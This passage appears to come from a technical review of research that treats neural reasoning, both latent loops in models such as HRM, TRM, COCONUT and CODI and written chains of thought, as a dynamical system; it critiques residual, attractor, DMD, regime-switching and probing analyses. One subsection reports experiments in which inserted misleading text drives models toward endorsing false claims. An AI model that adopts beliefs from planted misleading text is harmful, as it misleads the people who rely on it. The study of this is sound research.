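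Across these combinations of steps and restarts, a lower fixed-point residual went with a lower error rate. But the combinations used different amounts of computation, and more steps could lower both the average residual and the average error even if the residual doesn't predict which individual answers are right. Restarts helped only when each run had at least about four steps. With fewer steps, the runs have hardly begun to approach an attractor, so restarting mostly produces more unfinished answers.

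Huang, Geng and Kolter also work out when a low residual does guarantee a correct answer. Suppose that a fixed point z* decodes to the right answer and that, near it, each step shrinks distances to at most L times their size, with L below 1. A state z with residual r is then within r/(1 − L) of z*. Let γ be the smallest lead that any correct digit's score has over its closest rival at z*, and suppose that a lead changes by at most G per unit of distance. The decoded answer is correct if

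r < (1 − L)γ / G

With L = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 4, a residual below 0.05 is enough. But the argument assumes that z* is correct, and if z* is spurious, the same inequality guarantees the wrong answer.

Huang, Geng and Kolter restarted the model several times on each puzzle and chose the run with the lowest residual over its last three steps. This did at least as well as majority voting in their own networks, but it could do worse in an ordinary TRM because the run with the lowest residual had sometimes settled at a spurious attractor.

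Settling can be an excellent indicator of which puzzles a model has solved without guaranteeing that any particular answer is correct. In Krishna and colleagues' 1,000 sudokus, the solved runs had slowed down by step 512 and the unsolved ones hadn't, so movement separated them well. But Shi and colleagues' 239 wrong states were changing by less than three millionths of their length per step, and no threshold on movement would have caught them. The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* search for a fixed point on every puzzle and still get some hard sudokus wrong.

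A model can also give a correct answer without its state settling at a fixed point. On a Light-Up puzzle, which involves placing lamps on a grid, Shi and colleagues recorded a correct final answer from TRM while its state was still cycling through three positions and changing by 29% of its length per step.

The halting score is often a better guide to correctness than the residual because it is trained to predict correctness directly, but neither measure guarantees a correct answer. In Sghaier and colleagues' tests on hard mazes, at least one of 100 runs matched the reference path 95.7% of the time, but the run with the highest halting score matched it only 84.5% of the time.

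### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, meaning that it settles at the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not that point is correct. They base this on the plateaus, the sudden solutions and the benefit of repeated attempts.

With 50 empty cells, digits picked at random would all be right less than once in 10⁴⁷ tries, so the model can't be solving puzzles that way. The update map must do most of the solving, by carrying a whole region of starting states to the solution. Success looks like luck because it depends on whether the start falls in that region.

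During a plateau, the decoded answer has stopped improving, but the hidden state could still be making progress. In the arrow-following puzzle of Sesodia and colleagues, small looped models worked through the intermediate nodes before the final node became readable. Someone scoring only the final answer would have seen a plateau and then a sudden solution. A search that runs into dead ends would look much the same. Lai and colleagues found that runs passing close to saddles also switched more often between candidate answers, which fits a search better than a single guess.

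Majority voting doesn't settle the question either. If each of ten runs has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong runs all give different answers, the right answer gets the most votes about 95% of the time. If the wrong runs all give the same answer, that answer usually wins. A gain from voting therefore shows that right answers agree more often than wrong ones, but it doesn't show how any run found its answer. Voting would also help a careful solver who makes occasional slips, and it improves written reasoning in language models. Ren and Liu counted only halted runs in the vote, so some of the gain may come from the halting layer filtering out bad runs.

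Voting can even discard correct answers that a model has found. Sghaier and colleagues tested TRM on placing queens on a 16 × 16 board so that none attacks another, a puzzle that often has several solutions. Taking the most common answer from 20 runs lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 43.1%, because correct runs reached different solutions while wrong runs often gave the same answer. Choosing by halting score instead gave 75.5% accuracy.

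The two-dimensional map supports only part of the claim. It shows that, for one puzzle, the starting state determines whether HRM finds the solution within the run and how soon, but it doesn't show what HRM computes along the way.

At least for TRM, new attempts do more than give the network another random chance. The result depends heavily on the information in the clues, even when the first attempt has ended in the wrong basin. When Shi and colleagues took settled failures and added a digit suggested by TRM's scores to the puzzle, correct digits led to a solution in 73.9% of attempts and incorrect ones in 10.1%. Correcting a cell that TRM had got wrong also helped more than confirming one it already had right (74.9% against 49.1%).

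## Models that reason in a short sequence of latent thoughts

HRM and TRM can apply one fixed map for any number of steps. COCONUT and CODI usually stop after six latent thoughts, and each new thought joins the context that the next one attends to, so the map changes at every step. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Six states per problem are too few to support either description, and some of the measurements would look much the same if the states were unrelated. Experiments that change or remove individual thoughts give better evidence of what the thoughts do.

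### Feeding the hidden state back

In COCONUT, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, use the last hidden state itself as the next input:

z₁ = H(x), z₂ = H(x, z₁), …, z₆ = H(x, z₁, …, z₅)

Here x is the question and H is one full pass through the transformer. After the sixth thought, a marker switches the model back to text, and the model writes the answer.

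Training starts with ordinary written chains of thought. Each later stage replaces one more written step with latent thoughts, using two thoughts per step on GSM8K. After three of these stages, the model uses six latent thoughts, and a final stage deletes any remaining written steps. The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so it favors thoughts that help predict later steps and doesn't require them to encode the deleted ones. A GPT-2 model trained this way scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 16.5% for answering directly and 42.9% for a written chain. Without the gradual schedule, it scored 14.4%.

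*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as teacher and student in a single training stage. The teacher reads a written chain before answering, while the student generates six latent thoughts. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states in every layer towards the teacher's at one token, the colon just before the answer. The teacher's chain omits the last reasoning step, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before reusing it as input. With GPT-2, it scored 43.7%, almost the same as a written chain (44.1%).

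Neither method specifies what each thought should contain. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supervises the content of each thought with a second network, which has to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding thought. Wei and colleagues use this network's errors to adjust the thoughts during training, then discard the network. On GPT-2, the added supervision raised COCONUT's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, but CODI's only from 42.0% to 42.6%.

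Wei and colleagues developed SIM-CoT after finding that training COCONUT with five latent thoughts sometimes collapsed, with accuracy falling as low as 12.5%. The thoughts in a collapsed model became nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, without the operators needed to combine them. Small distances between thoughts can therefore mean that a model has lost information rather than settled on an answer.

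### Six points on a curve

Duraipandian and colleagues ran GPT-2-small versions of COCONUT and CODI, with and without SIM-CoT, on all 8,792 GSM8K problems. Most of these are training problems, and both methods learn from an expanded version of that training set, so most of the trajectories come from familiar questions. Each trajectory has six states of 768 numbers. With Δₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ for the step from one thought to the next, the measures are:

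- Step size: ‖Δₜ‖.
- Direction consistency: the cosine between Δₜ and Δₜ₋₁, which is 1 for a straight line, 0 for a right-angled turn and −1 for a reversal.
- Arc length: the sum of the five step sizes.
- Log ratio: λ(t) = log(‖Δₜ‖ / ‖Δₜ₋₁‖), which is negative when steps shrink. Duraipandian and colleagues call this a surrogate for Lyapunov sensitivity.
- Perturbation stability: the distance, at each step, between a normal run and one with random noise added to the input embeddings.

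CODI's log ratio stays near or below zero throughout, and SIM-CoT makes it more negative. COCONUT's log ratio jumps well above zero at step 3, and SIM-CoT removes this jump. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret the jump as the model branching across several candidate lines of reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the apparent expansion may only be a return to the normal step size. COCONUT takes an unusually short step from its second thought to its third, which the same paper treats as possible premature convergence. In the paper's numbering, that short step is the denominator of the log ratio at step 3. For example, step sizes of 5, 2 and 5 would give log ratios of −0.92 and then +0.92.

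The evidence on arc length is also inconsistent. According to the discussion, correct answers come from longer paths in COCONUT and shorter ones in CODI, which would suggest opposite strategies. But in the appendix, correct answers have slightly longer paths in both.

### Why the log ratio isn't a Lyapunov exponent

Suppose a trajectory has step sizes 8, 6, 3 and 3. Its log ratios are

ln(6/8) = −0.29, ln(3/6) = −0.69, ln(3/3) = 0

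The log ratios add up to −0.98, which is ln(3/8), because the intermediate step sizes cancel. Steps of 8, 40, 0.1 and 3 would give the same total. Six thoughts give five steps and four log ratios, so the average log ratio for a problem depends only on the sizes of the first and last steps.

A proper estimate of a Lyapunov exponent tracks the gap between two nearby trajectories, but the log ratio tracks only one trajectory. The two are related if a single map f produces each state from the previous one alone. Then Δₜ = f(zₜ) − f(zₜ₋₁), so the ratio is the factor by which f stretches the gap between two successive states. But that gap may be large, and it points in only one direction. For example, a trajectory that starts at (1, 0) under the map (x, y) → (0.5x, 1.2y) halves its step each time, which gives a log ratio of −0.69. The gap between it and a trajectory that starts at (1, 0.001) grows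 by 20% per step, and the largest Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.2, or +0.18.

In COCONUT and CODI, even this connection does not hold, because each thought depends on all the earlier ones. The opposite error is also possible. A model that produced the states 0, 1, 3 and 7 for every question would have growing steps and a positive log ratio, even though its trajectories never separate.

The noise test does compare two runs, but the noise goes into the input, which the model can attend to at every step. If the map x → 0.5x + e starts from 0, changing e from 1 to 1.1 produces a gap between the two runs that grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and then 0.175, even though the map halves any difference between states. A growing gap therefore doesn't show sensitivity to the starting state, although Duraipandian and colleagues interpret it that way. They plot this test only for the SIM-CoT versions. COCONUT's gaps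 are larger relative to the length of its states, but they attribute this to the states being shorter.

### Fitting a linear map to six states

Duraipandian and colleagues also use dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which approximates a trajectory by a single linear map:

1. Stack the first five states side by side as the columns of a matrix X = [z₁ … z₅], and their successors as Y = [z₂ … z₆].
2. Find the matrix A that brings AX as close as possible to Y, in the least-squares sense.
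3. Compute the eigenvalues of A. Each belongs to a pattern, or mode, that shrinks or grows from step to step by the same rule as for a Jacobian. A negative eigenvalue flips the pattern's sign at each step, and a complex pair rotates it.

If the state were a single number that took the values 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, the fit would give A = 0.5, with 0.5 as its only eigenvalue.

The matrix A has 589,824 entries, but six states of 768 numbers each give only 3,840 equations. For any six states, some A fits perfectly as long as the first five are linearly independent. The paper's settings keep all five modes, the most that six states allow, so a good fit to one problem is no evidence that the latent thoughts for that problem follow a linear rule.

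The eigenvalues can also mislead. If the six states are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the smallest matrix that fits them sends each state to the next and the sixth to zero. All its eigenvalues are 0, so DMD would class these unrelated states as extremely stable.

Duraipandian and colleagues use DMD mainly for visualization. CODI's states form two dense lobes, while COCONUT's spread outward in a butterfly shape. In two dimensions, adding SIM-CoT tightens CODI's lobes, but in three dimensions the SIM-CoT states spread outward much as COCONUT's do. Assigning a stability class from these shapes would be unwise.

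A better test is to fit one map to many problems and use it on new ones. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this with their own COCONUT and CODI models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They predicted each thought from the one to five thoughts before it, using either a linear map or a small neural network, and compared the results with copying the last thought. For GPT-2 models on arithmetic, both maps did much better than copying, with the neural network slightly ahead. This is good evidence that the thoughts change in ways that carry over from one problem to another. But the reported scores are averages over the number of earlier thoughts used, so they don't show that the last thought alone is enough to predict the next. Researchers have also tried fitting several linear regimes to written reasoning, but that would need longer sequences than these.

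The same test suggests that expansion is not a general property of COCONUT. When Aswal and colleagues trained COCONUT with Llama 3.2 1B as the base model instead of GPT-2, its latent thoughts on arithmetic hardly changed from one step to the next.

### Steps that mostly reverse

CODI's successive steps mostly point in opposing directions, which is unusual but possible for a state approaching an attractor. For example, the map x → −0.5x gives 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, reversing at every step but converging to 0 because the steps shrink. The map x → −x also reverses at every step, but its steps stay the same size and it never converges. Ordinary CODI looks more like the second map, since its step sizes stay roughly level. With SIM-CoT, CODI's steps shrink and turn at roughly right angles instead of reversing.

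Steps of similar length and negative cosines can also occur without any dynamics. If the thoughts were independent random vectors of about the same length, successive steps in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about −0.5 and log ratios close to zero. The cosine would be negative because each pair of successive steps shares a thought, which is the end of one step and the start of the next and so enters them with opposite signs. Shuffling the order of each problem's thoughts would be a simple check of how much CODI's pattern depends on the sequence.

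This evidence doesn't establish that CODI has an attractor, although it may have one. Showing that it does would require runs that start from perturbed latent thoughts on the same question and continue well past six steps.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one latent thought with zeros, let the model continue and checked whether its answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on which thought was replaced. COCONUT generally changed more answers than CODI built on the same base model. This fits the claim that CODI is more stable, but the cause is unclear. Its later thoughts may recover from the disturbance, or its answers may never have depended much on the missing thought.

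To trace the effect of zeroing a thought, Li and colleagues also decoded the answer at each later step. In models that write out their reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one, but in the latent models the influence often skipped steps. In COCONUT it often went directly from an early thought to the last. A curve through the six vectors does not show these direct influences between distant thoughts.

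### Storage, computation and shortcuts

CODI's reversals may occur because neighbouring thoughts do different jobs. According to *Scratchpad Thinking*, even-numbered thoughts in CODI store numbers and odd-numbered ones operate on them. Disturbing numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the researchers forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps. A state that alternates between two jobs could move back and forth between two regions without settling in either. The plots of Duraipandian and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. One projection separates CODI's early thoughts from its late ones, and another separates the middle thoughts from those at both ends.

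Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation without decoding the thoughts into tokens. For each thought, they counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the loss's sensitivity to it. In a GPT-2 version of CODI on arithmetic, the counts were 51, 14, 64, 18, 57 and 13. In a Llama version, they were 185, 159, 150, 214, 167 and 131, which do not alternate in the same way. When they did decode the thoughts, they also saw alternation in GPT-2 models that had never trained with CODI's method, including one trained only on written chains. So even if the cycle in GPT-2 is real, CODI's training may not be its cause.

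Removing all the thoughts shows how much a model needs them. Aswal and colleagues did this on arithmetic and on a task that requires following a path through a list of statements such as "every X is a Y". The placeholder model in the table follows COCONUT's training schedule but has fixed, learned tokens instead of thoughts, so no hidden state feeds back. All the models are GPT-2, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

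| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed | Path-following | Path-following, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Placeholder tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

COCONUT and CODI clearly rely on their thoughts for arithmetic but don't need them for path-following. This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' interpretation of COCONUT's thoughts on path-following as a breadth-first search that keeps several paths open and gradually eliminates the wrong ones. The placeholder model showed the same pattern of probabilities. The thoughts of COCONUT and CODI also barely changed from step to step on this task, so a test based on step size would count them as converged, even though the models answer just as well without them.

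A thought may affect a model's answer even if the model can do without it. Aswal and colleagues found that greatly amplifying the loss-sensitive part of COCONUT's thoughts changed its answers on path-following. They therefore treat a thought's influence as a matter of degree.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) looked for shortcuts in a small CODI model trained on arithmetic problems in which every intermediate value is known. The task is to start with the first number in a list and, for each number that follows, multiply by it, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the list 3, 4, 5, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

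On lists of three numbers, the intermediate value was readable in all six thoughts. To test which thoughts affected the answer, Liang and Pan changed the second number and then copied in hidden states from the original run. Copying at the marker before the first thought could restore every answer. Copying at the first thought restored about 80% of answers, at the second about 70%, and at later thoughts none. Information about the last number in the list went almost directly to the position where the model answers, and when Liang and Pan changed that number, copying any of the six thoughts restored no answers. The latent thoughts therefore carried only half of the calculation, and most of that half was done within the first few steps.

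With four or more multiplications, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan argue that using remainders after division by 50 lets the model compress the calculation, because some multiplications erase information about earlier values. After a multiplication by 10, for example, the result depends only on the previous value's remainder after division by 5. Dividing by a prime number instead removes this shortcut, because multiplying by any nonzero remainder preserves all the information. With prime numbers, the model's accuracy fell and the intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared.

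## Written reasoning as a trajectory from sentence to sentence

Six latent thoughts are too few to fit a separate rule to each problem, but researchers can pool thousands of written solutions and fit one set of rules to all of them. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) did this with one hidden state per sentence and found that four linear rules predict the next state better than a single rule. The rules describe how the states tend to move, but they don't show that a model has attractors. Other studies of written reasoning show that length, position and wording can easily produce similar patterns.

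### From sentences to four regimes

Carson and Reisizadeh recorded each model's final-layer hidden state at the end of every sentence it wrote. They chose sentences because the state moves much further between consecutive sentences than between consecutive tokens. Their data come from eight open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, answering benchmark questions on arithmetic, common sense and factual knowledge. About 9,800 solutions gave about 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per solution, so the fit depends on pooling many short trajectories.

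The procedure has six steps:

1. Discard every transition in which the state moves by 10 normalised units or less, to remove what they call jitter.
2. Use PCA to find the 40 directions in which the states vary most. These capture about half of the variance.
3. Fit one linear rule, hₜ₊₁ ≈ Ahₜ + c, to all the transitions.
4. Subtract the change this rule predicts from the actual change. Project what is left, the residual, onto the 40 directions.
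5. Sort the residuals into clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Two standard criteria that penalise extra clusters favoured four.
6. Fit a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with four regimes.

The single rule in step 3 has an R² of about 0.51, meaning that it explains about half of the variance. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

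The SLDS gives each regime its own rule. If regime z is active at sentence t, the next state is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + V(M_z Vᵀhₜ + b_z) + εₜ

- hₜ is the full hidden state at the end of sentence t.
- Vᵀ reduces the state to 40 numbers, and V converts 40 numbers back into a change in the full state.
- M_z is a 40 × 40 matrix that makes the change depend on the current state.
- b_z is a constant push, the same for every state in the regime.
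- εₜ is random noise, whose spread also depends on the regime.

A separate table T controls the switching, with T_ij as the probability that regime j follows regime i.

If the state is a single number and there is no noise, M = −0.5 and b = 1 give x + (−0.5x + 1) = 0.5x + 1, the map with an attracting fixed point at 2. A second regime with M = 0 and b = 1 gives x + 1, which has no fixed point. A trajectory that switches between these regimes approaches 2 in the first, drifts away in the second, and comes back when the first resumes.

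Nobody labels the regimes in advance, so the labels and the rules have to be estimated together. Expectation-maximization does this by alternating between two steps. It first holds the rules fixed and computes the probability of each regime at every sentence. It then holds those probabilities fixed, refits each rule by weighted least squares, and updates the noise and the switching table. A transition with an 80% chance of belonging to regime 1 counts as 0.8 of a data point for that regime's rule, and the other regimes share the remaining 0.2. Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the result can depend on the starting guess.

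### What the regimes add

Carson and Reisizadeh tested the parts of the model by removing them one at a time:

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Full SLDS, four regimes | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, without the projection to 40 directions | 0.60 |
| One regime, with the projection | 0.58 |
| One linear rule for the full state | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, constant pushes only (M = 0) | 0.35 |

With M at zero, the model copies the previous state and adds one of four constants, so copying alone would probably score no more than about 0.35. The scores in the other rows are well above that, so the state at the end of one sentence helps predict the state at the end of the next, beyond the similarity between neighbouring states.

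How much the regimes themselves contribute is less certain. The full model's R² on held-out data is about 0.68 in the main text but 0.74 in the table, and Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain the difference. Information from later states may also have leaked into the predictions. To predict the next state, the model needs the probability of each regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define these probabilities using only the states so far, but say they compute them with forward-backward inference, which normally uses the whole sequence. If the calculation included later states, the choice among the four rules depended partly on the state being predicted.

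A fitted SLDS transfers better to new tasks than to new models. An SLDS fitted to Llama 2 70B on GSM8K has an R² of 0.73 on that data and 0.65 when the same model answers StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. On Mistral 7B's solutions to GSM8K, its R² drops to 0.48. An SLDS fitted to Mistral on StrategyQA scores 0.71 on its own data, 0.63 on Mistral's GSM8K solutions and 0.42 on Llama's StrategyQA solutions. R² drops less between models of the same family, from 0.69 for Gemma 7B to 0.55 for Gemma 2B on the same task.

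This pattern suggests that the rules describe the habits of a particular model more than reasoning in general. But Carson and Reisizadeh don't say how they matched the directions of one model to those of the other, and the hidden states differ in size, with 8,192 numbers in Llama 2 70B and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The first direction in Llama may not correspond to the first in Mistral, so some of the drop may come from a poor match.

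### Clusters of steps are not basins

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes could be phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down, assembling an answer, exploring, or getting stuck in a failing loop. They don't check these labels against the text. They also compare the regimes to basins in a physical landscape. A particle moved around a landscape with several basins by random jolts spends most of its time near the bottoms, so its positions form clusters.

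Their clusters, however, consist of residuals, which are parts of steps, not positions. If someone repeatedly flips a coin to decide whether to walk one metre left or right, their steps form two distinct clusters, but they don't settle around any particular place.

A direct test for attractors would examine the fitted rules. Within the 40 directions, a regime has a fixed point where Mx + b = 0, and the point attracts if the spectral radius of I + M is below 1. The paper doesn't report the eigenvalues of I + M. In all other directions, the rule copies the state and adds noise, so it never pulls the state back.

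Even if all four rules were attracting, switching between them could make the system unstable. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, and so does the one with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Alternating them multiplies some disturbances by about 4.5 every two steps.

Discarding the small moves makes attractors even harder to find. A state near an attractor moves very little, so the filter removes the transitions where a solution might have settled. The filter could also create clusters. If the changes in a single number follow one bell curve, deleting every change between −10 and 10 leaves two humps. Pooling eight models could also create clusters if their residuals differ in size, and the paper doesn't report how the regimes divide among the models.

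Clusters of hidden states can also be unstable. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it solved mathematics problems. Clustering its raw or PCA-compressed states produced labels that switched frequently, while a representation trained to capture slower changes produced steadier phases. The experiment clustered states rather than residuals, so it is only indirect evidence about the SLDS.

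### When misleading text changes a stated belief

Carson and Reisizadeh also fitted an SLDS to runs in which a model could come to endorse a false claim. Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B wrote roughly 50 sentences per run on subjects that attract false claims. Some runs used neutral questions, and others had misleading text inserted at set points. After each sentence, a true-or-false question measured how strongly the model endorsed the false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most runs stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1.

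With three regimes (factual, uncertain and endorsing), the fitted model predicted which side a run would end on with accuracy 0.88 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. It is unclear how much better this is than simpler methods, because the paper gives conflicting baseline figures. Baseline accuracy ranges from 0.62 to 0.78 in the text but from 0.52 to 0.68 in the table. The R² of a single linear rule also differs, at about 0.45 in the text and 0.33 to 0.35 in the table.

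A more useful baseline would predict the outcome only from whether a run contained misleading text. If half of the runs did, three quarters of those ended in endorsement, and no neutral run did, this baseline would be correct 87.5% of the time.

One attractor is enough to explain two groups of outcomes, because the misleading text stays in the context, where the model can attend to it at every later sentence. The map x → 0.5x + e has only one attractor for any value of e, but raising e from 0 to 1 moves the state from 0 to 2 and keeps it there. Removing the misleading text partway through and checking whether the endorsement persists would help distinguish one attractor from two.

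### A region for each step

A language model can number its own reasoning steps, which gives them labels that the regimes of an SLDS lack. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to number their steps on GSM8K: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and R1-Distill, which was trained on the written reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker and the final-answer marker, and trained linear probes on these states to recognise each step.

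The probes recognised step 1 with over 99% accuracy in every layer, as expected, since the state just before "Step 1" comes from the end of the prompt, which always has the same wording. Step 5 was harder to recognise. Accuracy was 58% to 77% in the lowest layer and rose above 90% only after layer 6.

Sun and colleagues compare these accuracies with those of probes trained on shuffled labels, which scored 59%, but that baseline may be too low. The instruction-tuned model wrote 4.5 steps per solution on average, plus an answer marker, so any one step number accounts for less than a fifth of the states. Unless the test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a probe that always answered "no" would be right more than 80% of the time.

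To check that the regions aren't just a product of the requested format, they also let the instruction-tuned model choose its own format. It used numbered "Step" markers in 64.5% of solutions and paragraphs, lines or lists in most of the rest. On the solutions without "Step" markers, the original probes reached at least 84% in their best layers. The regions therefore depend on more than the word "Step", but they may still reflect position in the text, since step 4 always comes after step 3. A numbered list of unrelated facts would be a good control for this.

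The base model already has this structure of separate regions, and reasoning training changes it. Probes trained on one version of the model usually exceed 90% accuracy on another. In the lowest layer, accuracy for the final-answer marker was 99% in R1-Distill, 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned model. Steps 3 to 5 were less distinct in R1-Distill than in the other two.

Sun and colleagues call the early separation of the final answer faster convergence, meaning convergence over layers, not over sentences. R1-Distill wrote more steps than the instruction-tuned model, 6.9 on average. A state in the lowest layer contains little beyond the current token and perhaps some nearby context, so the early separation may simply reflect more distinctive wording before R1-Distill answers.

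### Right and wrong solutions part late

Sun and colleagues next compared how far the final-layer state moved in correct and incorrect solutions by the instruction-tuned model:

| Transition | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The trajectories of correct and wrong solutions start out similar, but the wrong ones have smaller steps at the end, so smaller late steps don't indicate a correct answer here.

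A classifier that used the last transition and the state before the answer marker could predict whether the answer would be right. Its AUC was 0.87 in the best layer of one run and 0.85 on average over three runs. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was about 0.63 using early steps, 0.65 using only the number of steps, and 0.77 using logit-lens measures such as the model's uncertainty. When the correct and incorrect solutions had similar lengths, the classifier's AUC was still 0.85, so length doesn't explain the result.

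In Sun and colleagues' experiments, averaged over three runs, the state before the answer marker predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.859 by itself and 0.853 with the last transition added. These averages don't support their conclusion that correctness is visible in how the model reaches its final state as well as in the state itself. The prediction also comes only after the model has written out its working.

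The classifier's score also depends heavily on the task and format. It scored 0.73 on the harder problems of MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On GSM8K itself, it scored only 0.60 when the model chose its own format.

### Pushing a solution back on course

The average path of correct solutions can guide new ones. Sun and colleagues averaged the states of correct training solutions at each step, using 128 PCA directions, and called the result the ideal trajectory. During a new solution, they measured the state's distance from this path before every step marker and kept a running total. If either the distance or the total exceeded a threshold, they pushed the state towards the path along 32 main directions.

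Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that the model had originally solved in six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven. It barely changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The six-step and seven-step percentages fit increases from 129 to 142 correct answers out of 171 and from 44 to 49 out of 65, so the gain is probably about 18 problems in a test set of 1,319.

This is causal evidence that changing the state at these points can change the answer. It doesn't show that the ideal trajectory is an attractor, which would draw back states that stray from it without any intervention. A comparison with pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much the path itself matters.

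Sun and colleagues also used the classifier to decide when to intervene. When it predicted an error, they inserted another "Step" marker before the answer to make the model continue. They did this in about 12% of solutions, correcting 26 wrong answers and making 14 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Inserting the marker in every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and always inserting a sentence about thinking more carefully lowered it by 36 points.

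The length of a solution is easier to control. Pushing states towards the region before the answer marker made solutions shorter, and pushing them away made them longer. Moderate pushes changed accuracy by about one percentage point, but strong ones trapped the model in repetitive loops.

### The same argument about different subjects

To separate logic from subject matter, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, created 30 logical arguments with 8 to 16 steps and rewrote each for 20 topics in four languages. The models read these texts and did not generate them. For each step, Zhou and colleagues averaged the final-layer states of its tokens to get a position yₜ, and then compared trajectories by three measures:

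- Position: yₜ itself.
- Velocity: the change from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
- Curvature: 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive positions.

Three points on a straight line have zero curvature. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a circle with a radius of about 0.71, so their curvature is about 1.41.

The table shows average similarities in Qwen3 0.6B between texts that share a feature. The values are cosines for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature. In the last row, the steps of each argument are in random order.

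| Shared feature | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Logic, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Position mostly reflects language, and curvature mostly reflects the logical template. Five other models gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues infer that language models internalise logic as a property of the path. However, the velocity result is weak in absolute terms, since a cosine of 0.17 is an angle of about 80 degrees.

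The rewritten versions of an argument may also share sentence forms and lengths as well as logic. If step 3 is a short assumption and step 4 a long conditional sentence in the original, the same is probably true in the other versions, and the path could bend in the same places for that reason. The shuffled texts don't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the match between sentence types as well as the logic. Invalid arguments with the same sentence forms and lengths would be a better control.

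Zhou and colleagues also assume that the positions are samples from an underlying smooth curve. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of positions, so no such set could contradict this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't be related to accuracy, because their models don't generate anything.

### Longer paths look less direct

Length distorts measurements of a path even if nothing else changes. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied this effect with directness:

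directness = distance between the first and last states / length of the path between them

A straight path has a directness of 1. A random walk of N equal steps has a directness of about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. Since models write more on hard problems, their paths on those problems will look less direct even if the model moves in the same way.

Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts on 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle. They recorded the state at every tenth token and estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. To correct for length, they predicted directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens and subtracted this prediction from the measured value.

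In programming, the correction changed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41. So on harder problems, their paths were more direct than their length would predict. For the ordinary models, the corrected median was −0.04. The two groups differed less in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and hardly at all on the logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24).

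The difference in programming persists among correct answers alone and among incorrect answers alone, so accuracy doesn't explain it. Its size depends on the formula used to correct for length, but the change of sign shows that an uncorrected comparison can give the wrong direction for the difference.

The correction matters for contrasts such as the one in *Beyond Scalars* (2026), which describes an incorrect mathematics solution as stalling and a correct one as "ballistic". Comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models also need models that are otherwise similar. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B, as its example of a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the two also differ in size, maker and training data.

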